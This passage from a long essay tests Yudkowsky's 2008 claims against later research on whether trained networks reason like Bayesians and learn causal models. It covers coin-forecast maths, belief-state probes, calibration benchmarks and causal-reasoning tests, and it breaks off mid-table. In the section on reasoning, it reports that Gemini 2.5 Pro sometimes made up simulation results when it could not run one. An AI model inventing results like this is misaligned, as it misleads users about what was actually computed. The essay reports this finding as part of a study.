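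Christiano thought this left some questions open. Moravec's graph marks both the supercomputer and the personal computer, and it isn't clear which one he was using to date AI. Taken literally, the rule about ordinary researchers also implies that ten thousand of them with a trillion dollars' worth of computing in 2010 would have produced general AI fairly soon, which Christiano found a bit less plausible. Gwern judged Moravec "pretty good" overall, but said he had played down the importance of training, overestimated robotics and tended to give dates that were too early.

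Still, forecasts since the 1990s that compared computing power with the brain's mostly pointed to the 2020s or 2030s, and Christiano thought they now looked better than those from any other method. In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky had made fun of a man who expected computers to match the brain on 27 April 2031. He was right to mock such a precise date, but the decade was a reasonable guess.

Cannell went further and credited Moravec with foreseeing that AI would work by copying the brain and would therefore resemble us. Moravec's method did predict the timing of AI well, but it did poorly at predicting how AI would work. Language models have some human-like biases, but human text explains these at least as plausibly as any likeness to the brain does, and Gwern pointed out that the transformer owes less to neuroscience than most designs do.

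### Scoring a tone of voice

Cannell agreed that Yudkowsky had been cautious about making predictions that later events could disprove, but added that he "surely did seem to exude skepticism". The dispute is therefore over whether an author should lose credit for a dismissive tone when he never stated a forecast.

Vaniver described two ways of scoring predictions. In the first, everyone who failed to make a correct prediction loses points to those who made one. In the second, people lose points for wrong predictions but not for saying nothing. He preferred the second for people with limited time and knowledge, who can't have a view on everything. He also suggested that if Yudkowsky had known how powerful neural networks would become, he probably wouldn't have said so publicly, because he thought they were dangerous.

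Turner answered that in that case he could have kept quiet about neural networks altogether. He could also have written his prediction down and published a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone check it later. Turner's argument is that if such a code would have raised our opinion of Yudkowsky's foresight, its absence must lower it. Say there was a 10% chance that he had secretly foreseen the success of networks, and that if he had, he would have published a code half the time. Since there is no code, the chance becomes

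(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

The essays lower Yudkowsky's credibility only slightly, because he didn't have much secret foresight to begin with. By the end of the exchange, Vaniver accepted that they are evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement about which research would work, though not necessarily about which would be safe. Turner said that in "a grown-up world" people would take their time and understand intelligence before building it.

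Their second scoring rule is fair to someone who stays silent, but Yudkowsky wasn't silent. Readers who concluded from the essays that neural networks were a poor bet had understood the tone correctly, and some readers chose what to study partly because of such impressions. An author who gains influence by sounding sure should lose some when things turn out differently. The loss should be smaller than for an explicit forecast, because nobody can tell whether the tone implied a 5% or a 30% chance of success. Yudkowsky's reaction to AlphaGo, which amazed him for months, helps narrow this down.

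How much that should count against his present warnings is a separate question. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his record, restates one of its main complaints in a later note. It says that nobody in the early and mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident of a fast take-off, a sudden leap in AI ability, because the arguments for one had significant gaps. This criticism of his confidence would stand even if a fast take-off happened.

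Turner objected to the form of Yudkowsky's argument. In a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky had said that gradient descent on a huge network would not produce something like a human who has learned not to steal, rather than just not to get caught. He argued that human brains come from evolution, which searched through compact sets of wiring instructions, and that gradient descent works differently. Turner thought this resembled the old dismissal of neural networks. He agreed with Yudkowsky's 2008 warning that sharing one feature with the brain doesn't guarantee sharing another, but argued that a difference from the brain doesn't guarantee a different result either, since aeroplanes differ from birds and still fly. Yudkowsky would have to explain which features of evolution's search give people their values, and why training can't supply them.

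## 2021 to 2026: do trained networks reason as probability theory says?

In the early 2010s, Jacob Cannell came to think that gradient descent, with a few simple tricks, is a reasonable general approximation of Bayesian inference. If so, the success of neural networks supports Yudkowsky's claim that learning systems work to the extent that they approximate probability theory, even though he had mocked the people who promoted them. Large language models are a good test of the claim because nobody designed them to be Bayesian.

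### What training rewards

Training a language model minimises the loss that the scaling laws predict, called the log loss because it adds up logarithms of probabilities. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the weights with the lowest total loss make the training text most probable. Statisticians call choosing these weights maximum likelihood. Builders often add a penalty on large weights, which acts as a bell-curve prior, as in the regularised regression that Yudkowsky discussed in 2008. Minimising the loss then means maximising the posterior probability of the weights.

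A Bayesian doesn't stop at the most probable answer, though, but averages over all of them. Suppose that a coin's chance of landing heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 throws. The most probable value of θ is 0.7. The forecast for the next throw has to allow for every other value that could have produced those throws:

P(heads next) = ∫ θ⁸(1 − θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = (1/1980) / (1/1320) = 8/12 ≈ 0.667.

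In general, the forecast is (heads + 1) / (throws + 2). After three heads in three throws, maximum likelihood gives a fourth head a probability of 100%, while this formula gives 80%.

A network can arrive at 0.667 without anyone telling it Bayes' theorem. Say it trains on throws from millions of coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and always has to predict the next throw. Among the coins that begin with one particular sequence of seven heads and three tails, two-thirds land heads on the eleventh throw. If the network gives heads a probability of p after that sequence, its average loss is −⅔ log p − ⅓ log(1 − p):

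| Forecast p | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.646 |
| 0.667 | 0.637 |
| 0.7 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.838 |

With a sigmoid output, the average slope of the loss with respect to the unit's total input is p − ⅔, where p is the forecast. Gradient descent therefore raises the forecast when it is below ⅔ and lowers it when it is above. The slope is small near ⅔, and the average loss at 0.7 is only about 0.003 higher than at ⅔, so a network may need many coins to learn the difference.

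Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give the general proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. When sequences come from many different sources, the posterior predictive probability gives the lowest average log loss. This is the average of the sources' predictions, each weighted by how probable that source is given the sequence so far. The prior is the mixture of sources in the training data. If half the training coins had a bias of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, the best forecast after the same ten throws would be 0.744.

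Yudkowsky told Hanson that the first general AI would need Bayes' rule, but not as a formula written into it. Programmers don't write the formula into language models, but the training objective still pushes the networks towards the answers it would give. So Bayesian answers from a trained network aren't evidence of a Bayesian design. The proof doesn't guarantee that a particular network will reach those answers.

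### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Cannell's claim is about how training chooses the weights. Training normally uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the steps are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that if the step size stays constant, the weights move to a low point of the loss and then bounce around near it. With suitable settings, the values they take there approximate a sample from the posterior. Traditionally, the steps shrink and the weights settle at the low point. *MCMC* (2025) draws a similar contrast between ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which searches for one best setting, and a version with added noise that samples the posterior. Taken literally, then, Cannell's claim holds only for unusual ways of running stochastic gradient descent.

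Trained networks match probability theory better when one looks at what they do and ignores their individual weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 images until it got all of them right. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 new images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label those images, and a network could in principle have learned any of them.

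They repeated this a million times from different random starting weights and counted how often each labelling came up. For comparison, they estimated how often each would come up if they drew weights at random, without training, and kept only the networks that got all 10,000 training images right. This is exact Bayesian updating, with the random starting weights as the prior. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they used a mathematical approximation for very wide networks and drew a million samples from that.

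The 913 labellings that both methods produced accounted for 97.70% of the results of gradient descent and 99.96% of the results of the Bayesian method. For each method, a few tens of labellings made up 90% of the results. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and the Bayesian method got 1.61% wrong. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for photographs of clothing and for film reviews, with small differences that depended on the training method and its settings.

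This is good evidence for Cannell, at least in small tasks with two possible answers. It also suggests that networks generalise well mostly because they prefer simple rules even before training, which fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about inductive bias. However, this prior comes from the usual random starting weights, and nobody chose it because it described handwritten digits. The comparison also covers only networks that fit their training data perfectly, which language models never do because text is partly unpredictable.

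Cannell had also concluded that gradient descent is good at finding the lowest loss when a network has more weights than it needs, though people had assumed it would often get stuck in a poor solution. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which networks perfectly learned random labels for a set of photographs. The result supports Cannell's conclusion, but it also shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee good predictions, since a network that has memorised random labels can't predict the labels of new photographs.

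### Learning from examples in a prompt

A trained language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from lists like this.

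Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the ability comes from predicting long documents. A biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognises a biography can predict it better. In a prompt, the model can infer what the examples have in common in the same way:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

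where the sum runs over the possible concepts. For instance, suppose a name is followed by an occupation nine times in ten and by a nationality one time in ten, and that each example in the prompt is 20 times as probable if the concept is nationality. After one example the odds are 20 to 9 for nationality, or 69%. After two they are 400 to 9, or 98%.

Real prompts are odd documents, because a biography rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become as good as possible with enough examples, if each example gives more information about the concept than the odd transitions obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the documents come from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step.

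They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more or longer examples. The shared concepts in the training documents were crucial to this ability. But larger networks learned better from prompts even when their training loss was no lower, which the theory doesn't explain. The order of the examples also affected the results.

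### Beliefs inside the network

If a network keeps track of the hidden states of a process, it should be possible to find its probabilities for those states inside the network. Take a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started sees a 1. This is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the next symbol is the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is another 1, that second 1 must be the random digit, and the observer knows that a 0 follows. The observer's probabilities for the hidden state are called its belief state.

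Different belief states can lead to the same forecast. Before seeing anything, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances. After a 1 and then a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the forecast is the same. But one more symbol will now reveal where the process is, which the first symbol alone could not do. A network that only has to predict the next symbol therefore benefits from distinguishing the two situations.

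In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from a process with three hidden states. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, which correspond to a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. After computing the fractal, they fitted a linear formula that turns the 64 numbers in the network's last layer into the three probabilities, and the formula's outputs reproduced the fractal. This also happened when they fitted the formula to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the inputs, the formula's outputs collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

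A second process produced two random bits and then their XOR. Many belief states in this process give the same forecast, so Shai and colleagues could check whether the network stored only forecasts. Distances between its internal states matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). They noted that they had found the beliefs but hadn't tested whether the network updates them by anything like Bayes' theorem.

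Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that Bayesians would eventually explain which regularities a working network exploits, and even attach meanings to its weights. The fractal is one of the best results in his favour, because the theory predicted a complicated pattern that nobody would have looked for otherwise. However, the networks were tiny, and the researchers had written the process that produced the data.

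Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, without further training. Linear formulas recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state inside a model with a different one, its predictions shifted to those that follow from the new belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

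Short-range patterns explain some of the match. For most of the processes, sequences with only those patterns also gave a surprisingly high R². The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a program that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues had also picked processes that the models could predict well. The intervention is better evidence than the R² figures, because it shows that the models use some of what the formulas pick out.

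*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on documents closer to normal language, with a hidden variable that could be in any of eight states. It found a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs inside the model.

### The same objective in different networks

Agarwal and colleagues tested how close small networks can get to the exact answers in tasks with far too many possibilities to memorise. In one task, each sequence uses a new code that pairs 20 symbols with 20 others. After 15 pairs have been shown, five symbols are left, so the correct forecast gives each a 20% probability, which is 2.32 bits of uncertainty. A transformer with 2.7 million weights was off by 0.003 bits on average. Another task required tracking a hidden Markov model, and a third, recalling which item had appeared with a given cue.

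They compared the transformer with Mamba, the older LSTM and a multilayer perceptron. Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence step by step and carry forward a summary of what they have read so far. The multilayer perceptron receives the whole sequence at once and has no components designed for sequences.

| Network | Secret code, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall, correct answers |
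|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

All four designs were trained to reduce the log loss, and the same answers were optimal for each, but only some designs came close to them. The objective therefore explains what the networks are pushed towards, while design and training determine how close they get. This makes the claim that Bayesian reasoning is the standard more informative than it looked in 2008, because one can now measure how far a network is from that standard and see which parts of its design bring it closer.

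The researchers also tried longer sequences. A transformer tuned for the hidden Markov task had an error of 0.000075 bits on 20-step sequences, the length it had trained on. At 50 steps the error was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times as large but still small. A version trained without attention (the transformer's mechanism for looking up earlier positions) in its top two layers had an error of 1.79 bits at 50 steps. The full network had evidently learned a method that it could keep applying beyond its training length, at least for a while.

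The "geometry" in the title is the way the network arranges information. In the first layer, the symbols get nearly independent directions, like the axes of a graph. Later layers narrow attention to the possibilities that remain, and the internal states line up along a curve according to how much uncertainty is left. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), gives a partly conjectural explanation of why training produces this arrangement. In its account, attention shifts towards the positions that reduce the loss more than average, and the information stored there changes to suit the predictions that use it.

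Agarwal and colleagues say that each of their networks has one fixed set of weights, not the range of possible weights that a fully Bayesian learner would hold. The updating happens as the network processes its input.

### A rule that language models break

Language models learn from messier data, and it's harder to say what their right answers are. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. If the order of the throws doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast shouldn't change on average when she imagines further throws. After 7 heads in 10, her forecast is 8/12. Another head would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. On average she expects

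(8/12 × 9/13) + (4/12 × 8/13) = 104/156 = 8/12.

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A model that breaks it changes its mind, on average, because of data it has made up itself.

This could matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model breaks the rule, its conclusion may depend on which patient's result it fills in first.

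Falck and colleagues gave several models the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When the models added 100, more fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the rule in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also broke it when the data described whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The paper concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

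That is right for the kind of Bayesian they tested, who is sure that order doesn't matter. Someone who suspects that the coin may change partway through doesn't have to obey the rule, and neither does a model trained on ordinary text, where order usually matters. But a defender who picks a new prior after every failed test makes the claim impossible to refute. For most purposes, the size of a model's departure from Bayesian prediction matters more than whether there is one, so *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes a more useful position. It accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but points out that a model's total log loss can still be close to that of a Bayesian.

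*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) examined how models revise their forecasts of coin throws. All the models tested favoured heads before seeing any throws. Showing a model some throws changed its forecasts, but telling it that the coin was biased often had little effect. The researchers then switched the coin from 75% heads to 25% after 50 throws. The models' forecasts fitted the Bayesian formula fairly well if the formula gave older throws less weight. With a discount of 10% per throw, for example, a throw from ten throws ago would count for about a third as much as a new one. Discounting older throws is sensible when the coin's bias can change, but it wastes information when the bias is fixed.

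### Calibration

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 100 coin throws one at a time and compared each forecast with (heads + 1) / (throws + 2). The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

The larger models also had trouble using what they had worked out. In another task, they had to decide which of four types of film viewer a person was and then predict that person's rating of a new film. They identified the type better than small models did, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In a system that combined its beliefs by the rules of probability, better identification would lead to better predictions.

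One likely reason for such errors is the further training that models receive after learning to predict text. This later training rewards helpful answers, and the argument about log loss gives no reason to expect it to preserve good probabilities. Falck and colleagues suggest it may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse with coins than the largest GPT-3 model. All seven models in Samanta and colleagues' study had also received this training, so the study can't separate its effects from those of model size.

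*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models come fairly close to Bayesian updating when they weigh evidence in a trial, but depart from it even when the prompt tells them to follow Bayes' theorem.

### Letting the model do the sums

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a much larger effect from letting models write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers first checked whether a model's probabilities fit together. If a model gives a film a 60% chance of scoring at least 95% with critics and a 50% chance of scoring less, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Exactly one bet would pay out, so the model would lose 10 cents whatever the film scored. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they could usually construct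 a sure loss like this. When they asked the questions within a single conversation, they could do so in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The main test used invented proteins, so that the models couldn't have read about them. A model had to identify which of eight kinds a protein was by choosing among six experiments. It received all the relevant probabilities and had to update its beliefs after each result. By the end, models that answered immediately gave the correct kind a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did.

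With reasoning switched on, newer models set up Bayes' theorem correctly and came very close to the exact answers. Most of their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes made up the results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

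This result directly supports using probability theory as a standard. In a task where probability theory is the best possible method, the models that came closer to it also identified more proteins. The result only weakly supports the idea that everything useful in a network is implicitly Bayesian, because the same networks failed when they answered immediately and succeeded when they wrote down a theorem that people had discovered and explained in the training text.

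## 2018 to 2026: do trained networks learn causes?

To act well, a system needs to know what would happen if it changed something, and no amount of accurate prediction guarantees that.

Yudkowsky wrote little about learning causes in his 2008 essays on AI. He praised Pearl's networks for handling effects with several possible causes, as the burglar alarm does, and he told Hanson that programmers couldn't leave causal graphs out of the first general AI. He went further that May in *Timeless Causality*, a post about physics, arguing that statistical independence between variables can reveal the direction of causation even without a clock. But he didn't say whether neural networks could learn causes. The machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf recalled in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks, became a staple of the field,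 but that most researchers avoided presenting them as causal.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| | Took the drug | Recovered | Didn't take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
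| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. The totals in the bottom row make it look harmful because doctors gave it mostly to people who were less likely to recover anyway. If everyone took the drug, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% would recover, compared with 60% if nobody did.

Pearl writes do(drug) for giving people the drug, as opposed to seeing who took it. He calculates the effect with the adjustment formula:

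P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity),

where the sum runs over severe and mild. The ordinary conditional probability differs only in its last factor:

P(recovery | drug) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity | drug).

Of the patients who took the drug, 80% were severe cases, so this gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

The adjustment formula is correct here only if severity is the one thing that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, and if the drug doesn't affect severity. The table doesn't show whether these conditions hold. Every number could be the same if doctors had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and the rows stood for high and low blood pressure an hour later. In that case, the drug would be raising blood pressure, and giving it to everyone would cut recoveries from 72% to 58%.

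A predictor that had learned every probability in the table still couldn't be used to choose between these two stories. Bayesian updating can compare them, but they predict the same observations, so data from more patients of the same kind would never change the odds. An experiment would, and so would knowing when the measurements were taken. In an interview published by the software company causaLens, Pearl said that causation needs a new language and that "you cannot do with Bayesian". He is right about the language, but probability theory is still the way to weigh causal hypotheses once they have been stated.

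A Bayesian network becomes a causal model if its arrows run from causes to effects. To calculate the effect of an intervention, one deletes the arrows into the variable that was set. Hearing a burglar alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to 37%, but if the owner sets off the alarm with the test button, the probability stays at 0.1%.

### Pearl's charge of curve fitting

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (January 2018), Pearl sorted questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association covers questions such as how often patients who take a drug recover, and intervention covers questions such as how many would recover if everyone were given it. Counterfactuals cover questions such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without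 it.

Even a perfect experiment can leave that last kind of question open. The drug raises recoveries from 40 to 50 in every 100 severe cases. That result is consistent with the drug helping ten people and harming nobody, in which case 40 of the 50 would have recovered anyway. It is also consistent with the drug helping 40 and harming 30, in which case only ten of the 50 would have.

Pearl argued that a system can answer questions at one level only if it has information from that level or a higher one. He wrote that deep learning finds patterns in observed data, which puts it on the lowest level beside "textbook curve-fitting exercises". Changing the system's objective wouldn't help if the new objective still referred only to the data. He compared machine learning to natural selection, which took millions of years to produce eagles' eyesight. Humans built eyeglasses and telescopes within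 about a thousand years because they could imagine changes to a mental model of the world. He also put ordinary Bayesian networks, Yudkowsky's favourite example, on the lowest level, so his criticism applies to them as much as to neural networks.

The barrier applies to a system that only receives measurements. But language models train on text, which includes people's accounts of what happened when they tried things. A model trained on the report of a drug trial has information about an intervention, so by Pearl's rule it may be able to answer questions about interventions.

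In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his assessment. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, praised him for an "unexpected show of rationality". According to a summary of another conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, Pearl accepts that language models can learn from the causal models in what people have written. He doesn't count this as learning causes from data, and he called the language models' output a "salad of rumors".

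The philosophers Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models like GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, though his theory of causal models is still valuable. They are right if Pearl was predicting which questions machines would be able to answer. But the models don't refute his argument about what observations alone can establish, because they had more than observations to learn from.

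### What a robust agent must have learned

Another approach is to ask what a system must have learned to have the abilities it has. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a decision after someone has intervened in its environment. The agent knows about the intervention but can't retrain. Its regret is the amount by which its results fall short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt proved that if the regret is small for a large enough set of interventions, one can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

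To illustrate the reconstruction, suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on, without seeing it. The lamp is normally on with probability p. If somebody forces it off with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, it is on with probability (1 − q)p. A perfect agent changes its guess from "on" to "off" when this falls below one half. If the change comes at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Somebody then holds the wall switch up and repeats the test. If the change now comes at q = 0.444, p is 0.9 with the switch up, so the switch affects the lamp. The general proof uses such turning points for every variable that matters to the agent's goal.

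Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need similar knowledge.

The theorem's assumptions exclude many cases. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, which fits diagnosis but not driving. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment. The agent must also perform well under interventions on every relevant variable, and under every mixture of those interventions. A system that does well only on data like its training data doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem implies nothing about what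 it has learned. An agent that meets a weaker condition may know only some of the causes.

### What long plans require

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Here the model is predictive, and consists of the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. The agent must be able to pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. It is then possible to recover each probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

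√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle 51 steps must have learned the probability to within about 11 percentage points. At 5,001 steps, the margin shrinks to about one point. If P is 1%, the margin at 51 steps is about two points, twice P itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such rare events.

The proof has the agent choose between two goals, such as making a door open at most k times in 100 pushes or making it open more than k times. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, a good agent starts to prefer the first goal when k reaches about 70, so the k at which it switches reveals the probability.

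Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action. This bears on Yudkowsky's dispute with Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. Brooks's insect-like robot can manage with reflexes, but an agent that reliably carries out long and varied plans needs a model of the world, whether or not its builders intended it to have one.

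The theorem covers environments that the agent can see completely and that have fixed rules and a finite number of states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment. In both cases, "contain" means that someone could extract the model from the agent's behaviour, even though the agent may not use it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use "world model" loosely, for anything from a video generator to a simulator.

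A predictive model also needs less causal knowledge than a robust agent. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light and a fan at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether the light triggers the fan or the fan triggers the light. If somebody removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the fan will still run.

These theorems resemble Yudkowsky's argument that any mind with accurate beliefs must have Bayesian structure somewhere, but they are much more precise. Richens and his colleagues state in advance how well an agent must perform and how accurate its model must then be, so a reader could recognise a counterexample.

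### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law of force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, until it predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

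They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the network's answers followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five laws were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When a simple method was given the true positions, speeds and masses, the program found the correct law from its answers.

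Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves tended to treat two different boards alike in new tasks if both allowed the same next moves. By contrast, the small network in the experiment by Shai and colleagues kept apart belief states that led to the same forecast. These findings can both be true, since a network may store a distinction but not rely on it when learning something new.

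Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa's team had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their network the actual coordinates, with some random noise added during training so that it would learn to recover from its own errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see:

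| Positions visible | Match with the force (R²) | Match with the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network did what Kepler did and fitted an ellipse. With two positions it had to do something closer to Newton's calculation, because over a short time step t

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²,

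and the acceleration depends on the force.

This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, but it also supports Vafa's larger point, because the network with the long history predicted orbits more accurately. Training for prediction alone would therefore favour the ellipse. Liu and colleagues got the force by building in an assumption they already knew to be correct. Their task was also easier because every sun had the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine the force.

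This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the orbit networks only made predictions and didn't have to handle interventions. But it shows that a system can make nearly optimal predictions without learning the law that produces the data.

### Causal questions with shortcuts

Researchers often test language models on questions from CLADDER, a program released in 2023. It generates yes-or-no questions about causes, complete with probabilities and a description of what affects what. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, compared language models with a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees. The forest used only surface features, such as the length of the question and the first two probabilities in it. They also tried CounterBench, a separate test with similar questions. Guessing gives 50% on both:

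| System | CLADDER | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on CLADDER | 86.8% | 79.1% |

Many CLADDER questions have a shortcut. You can usually tell whether a treatment helps by checking which of the first two probabilities is larger. This shortcut would fail on the totals for the drug, where 58% is less than 72% although the drug works. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the description of what affects what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had always answered one question correctly, but it almost never did after they removed "hard" from "hard-working".

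Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLADDER questions in training and learned their patterns. The high scores are therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning. But four open models that the researchers trained on CLADDER scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, and the forest scored 79%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned the same patterns, it should also have beaten chance there. The forest's score also suggests that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own, so a low score on it is hard to interpret.

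### Letting models choose the experiments

A better test makes a model find the causes itself. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates broken systems such as greenhouses and data centres. Each has about 25 controls with randomly assigned roles, so a model can't rely on what it has read about greenhouses. The model may run 15 experiments and must then recommend a repair and explain the fault. A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

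GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The share of working repairs, with or without a correct explanation, depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
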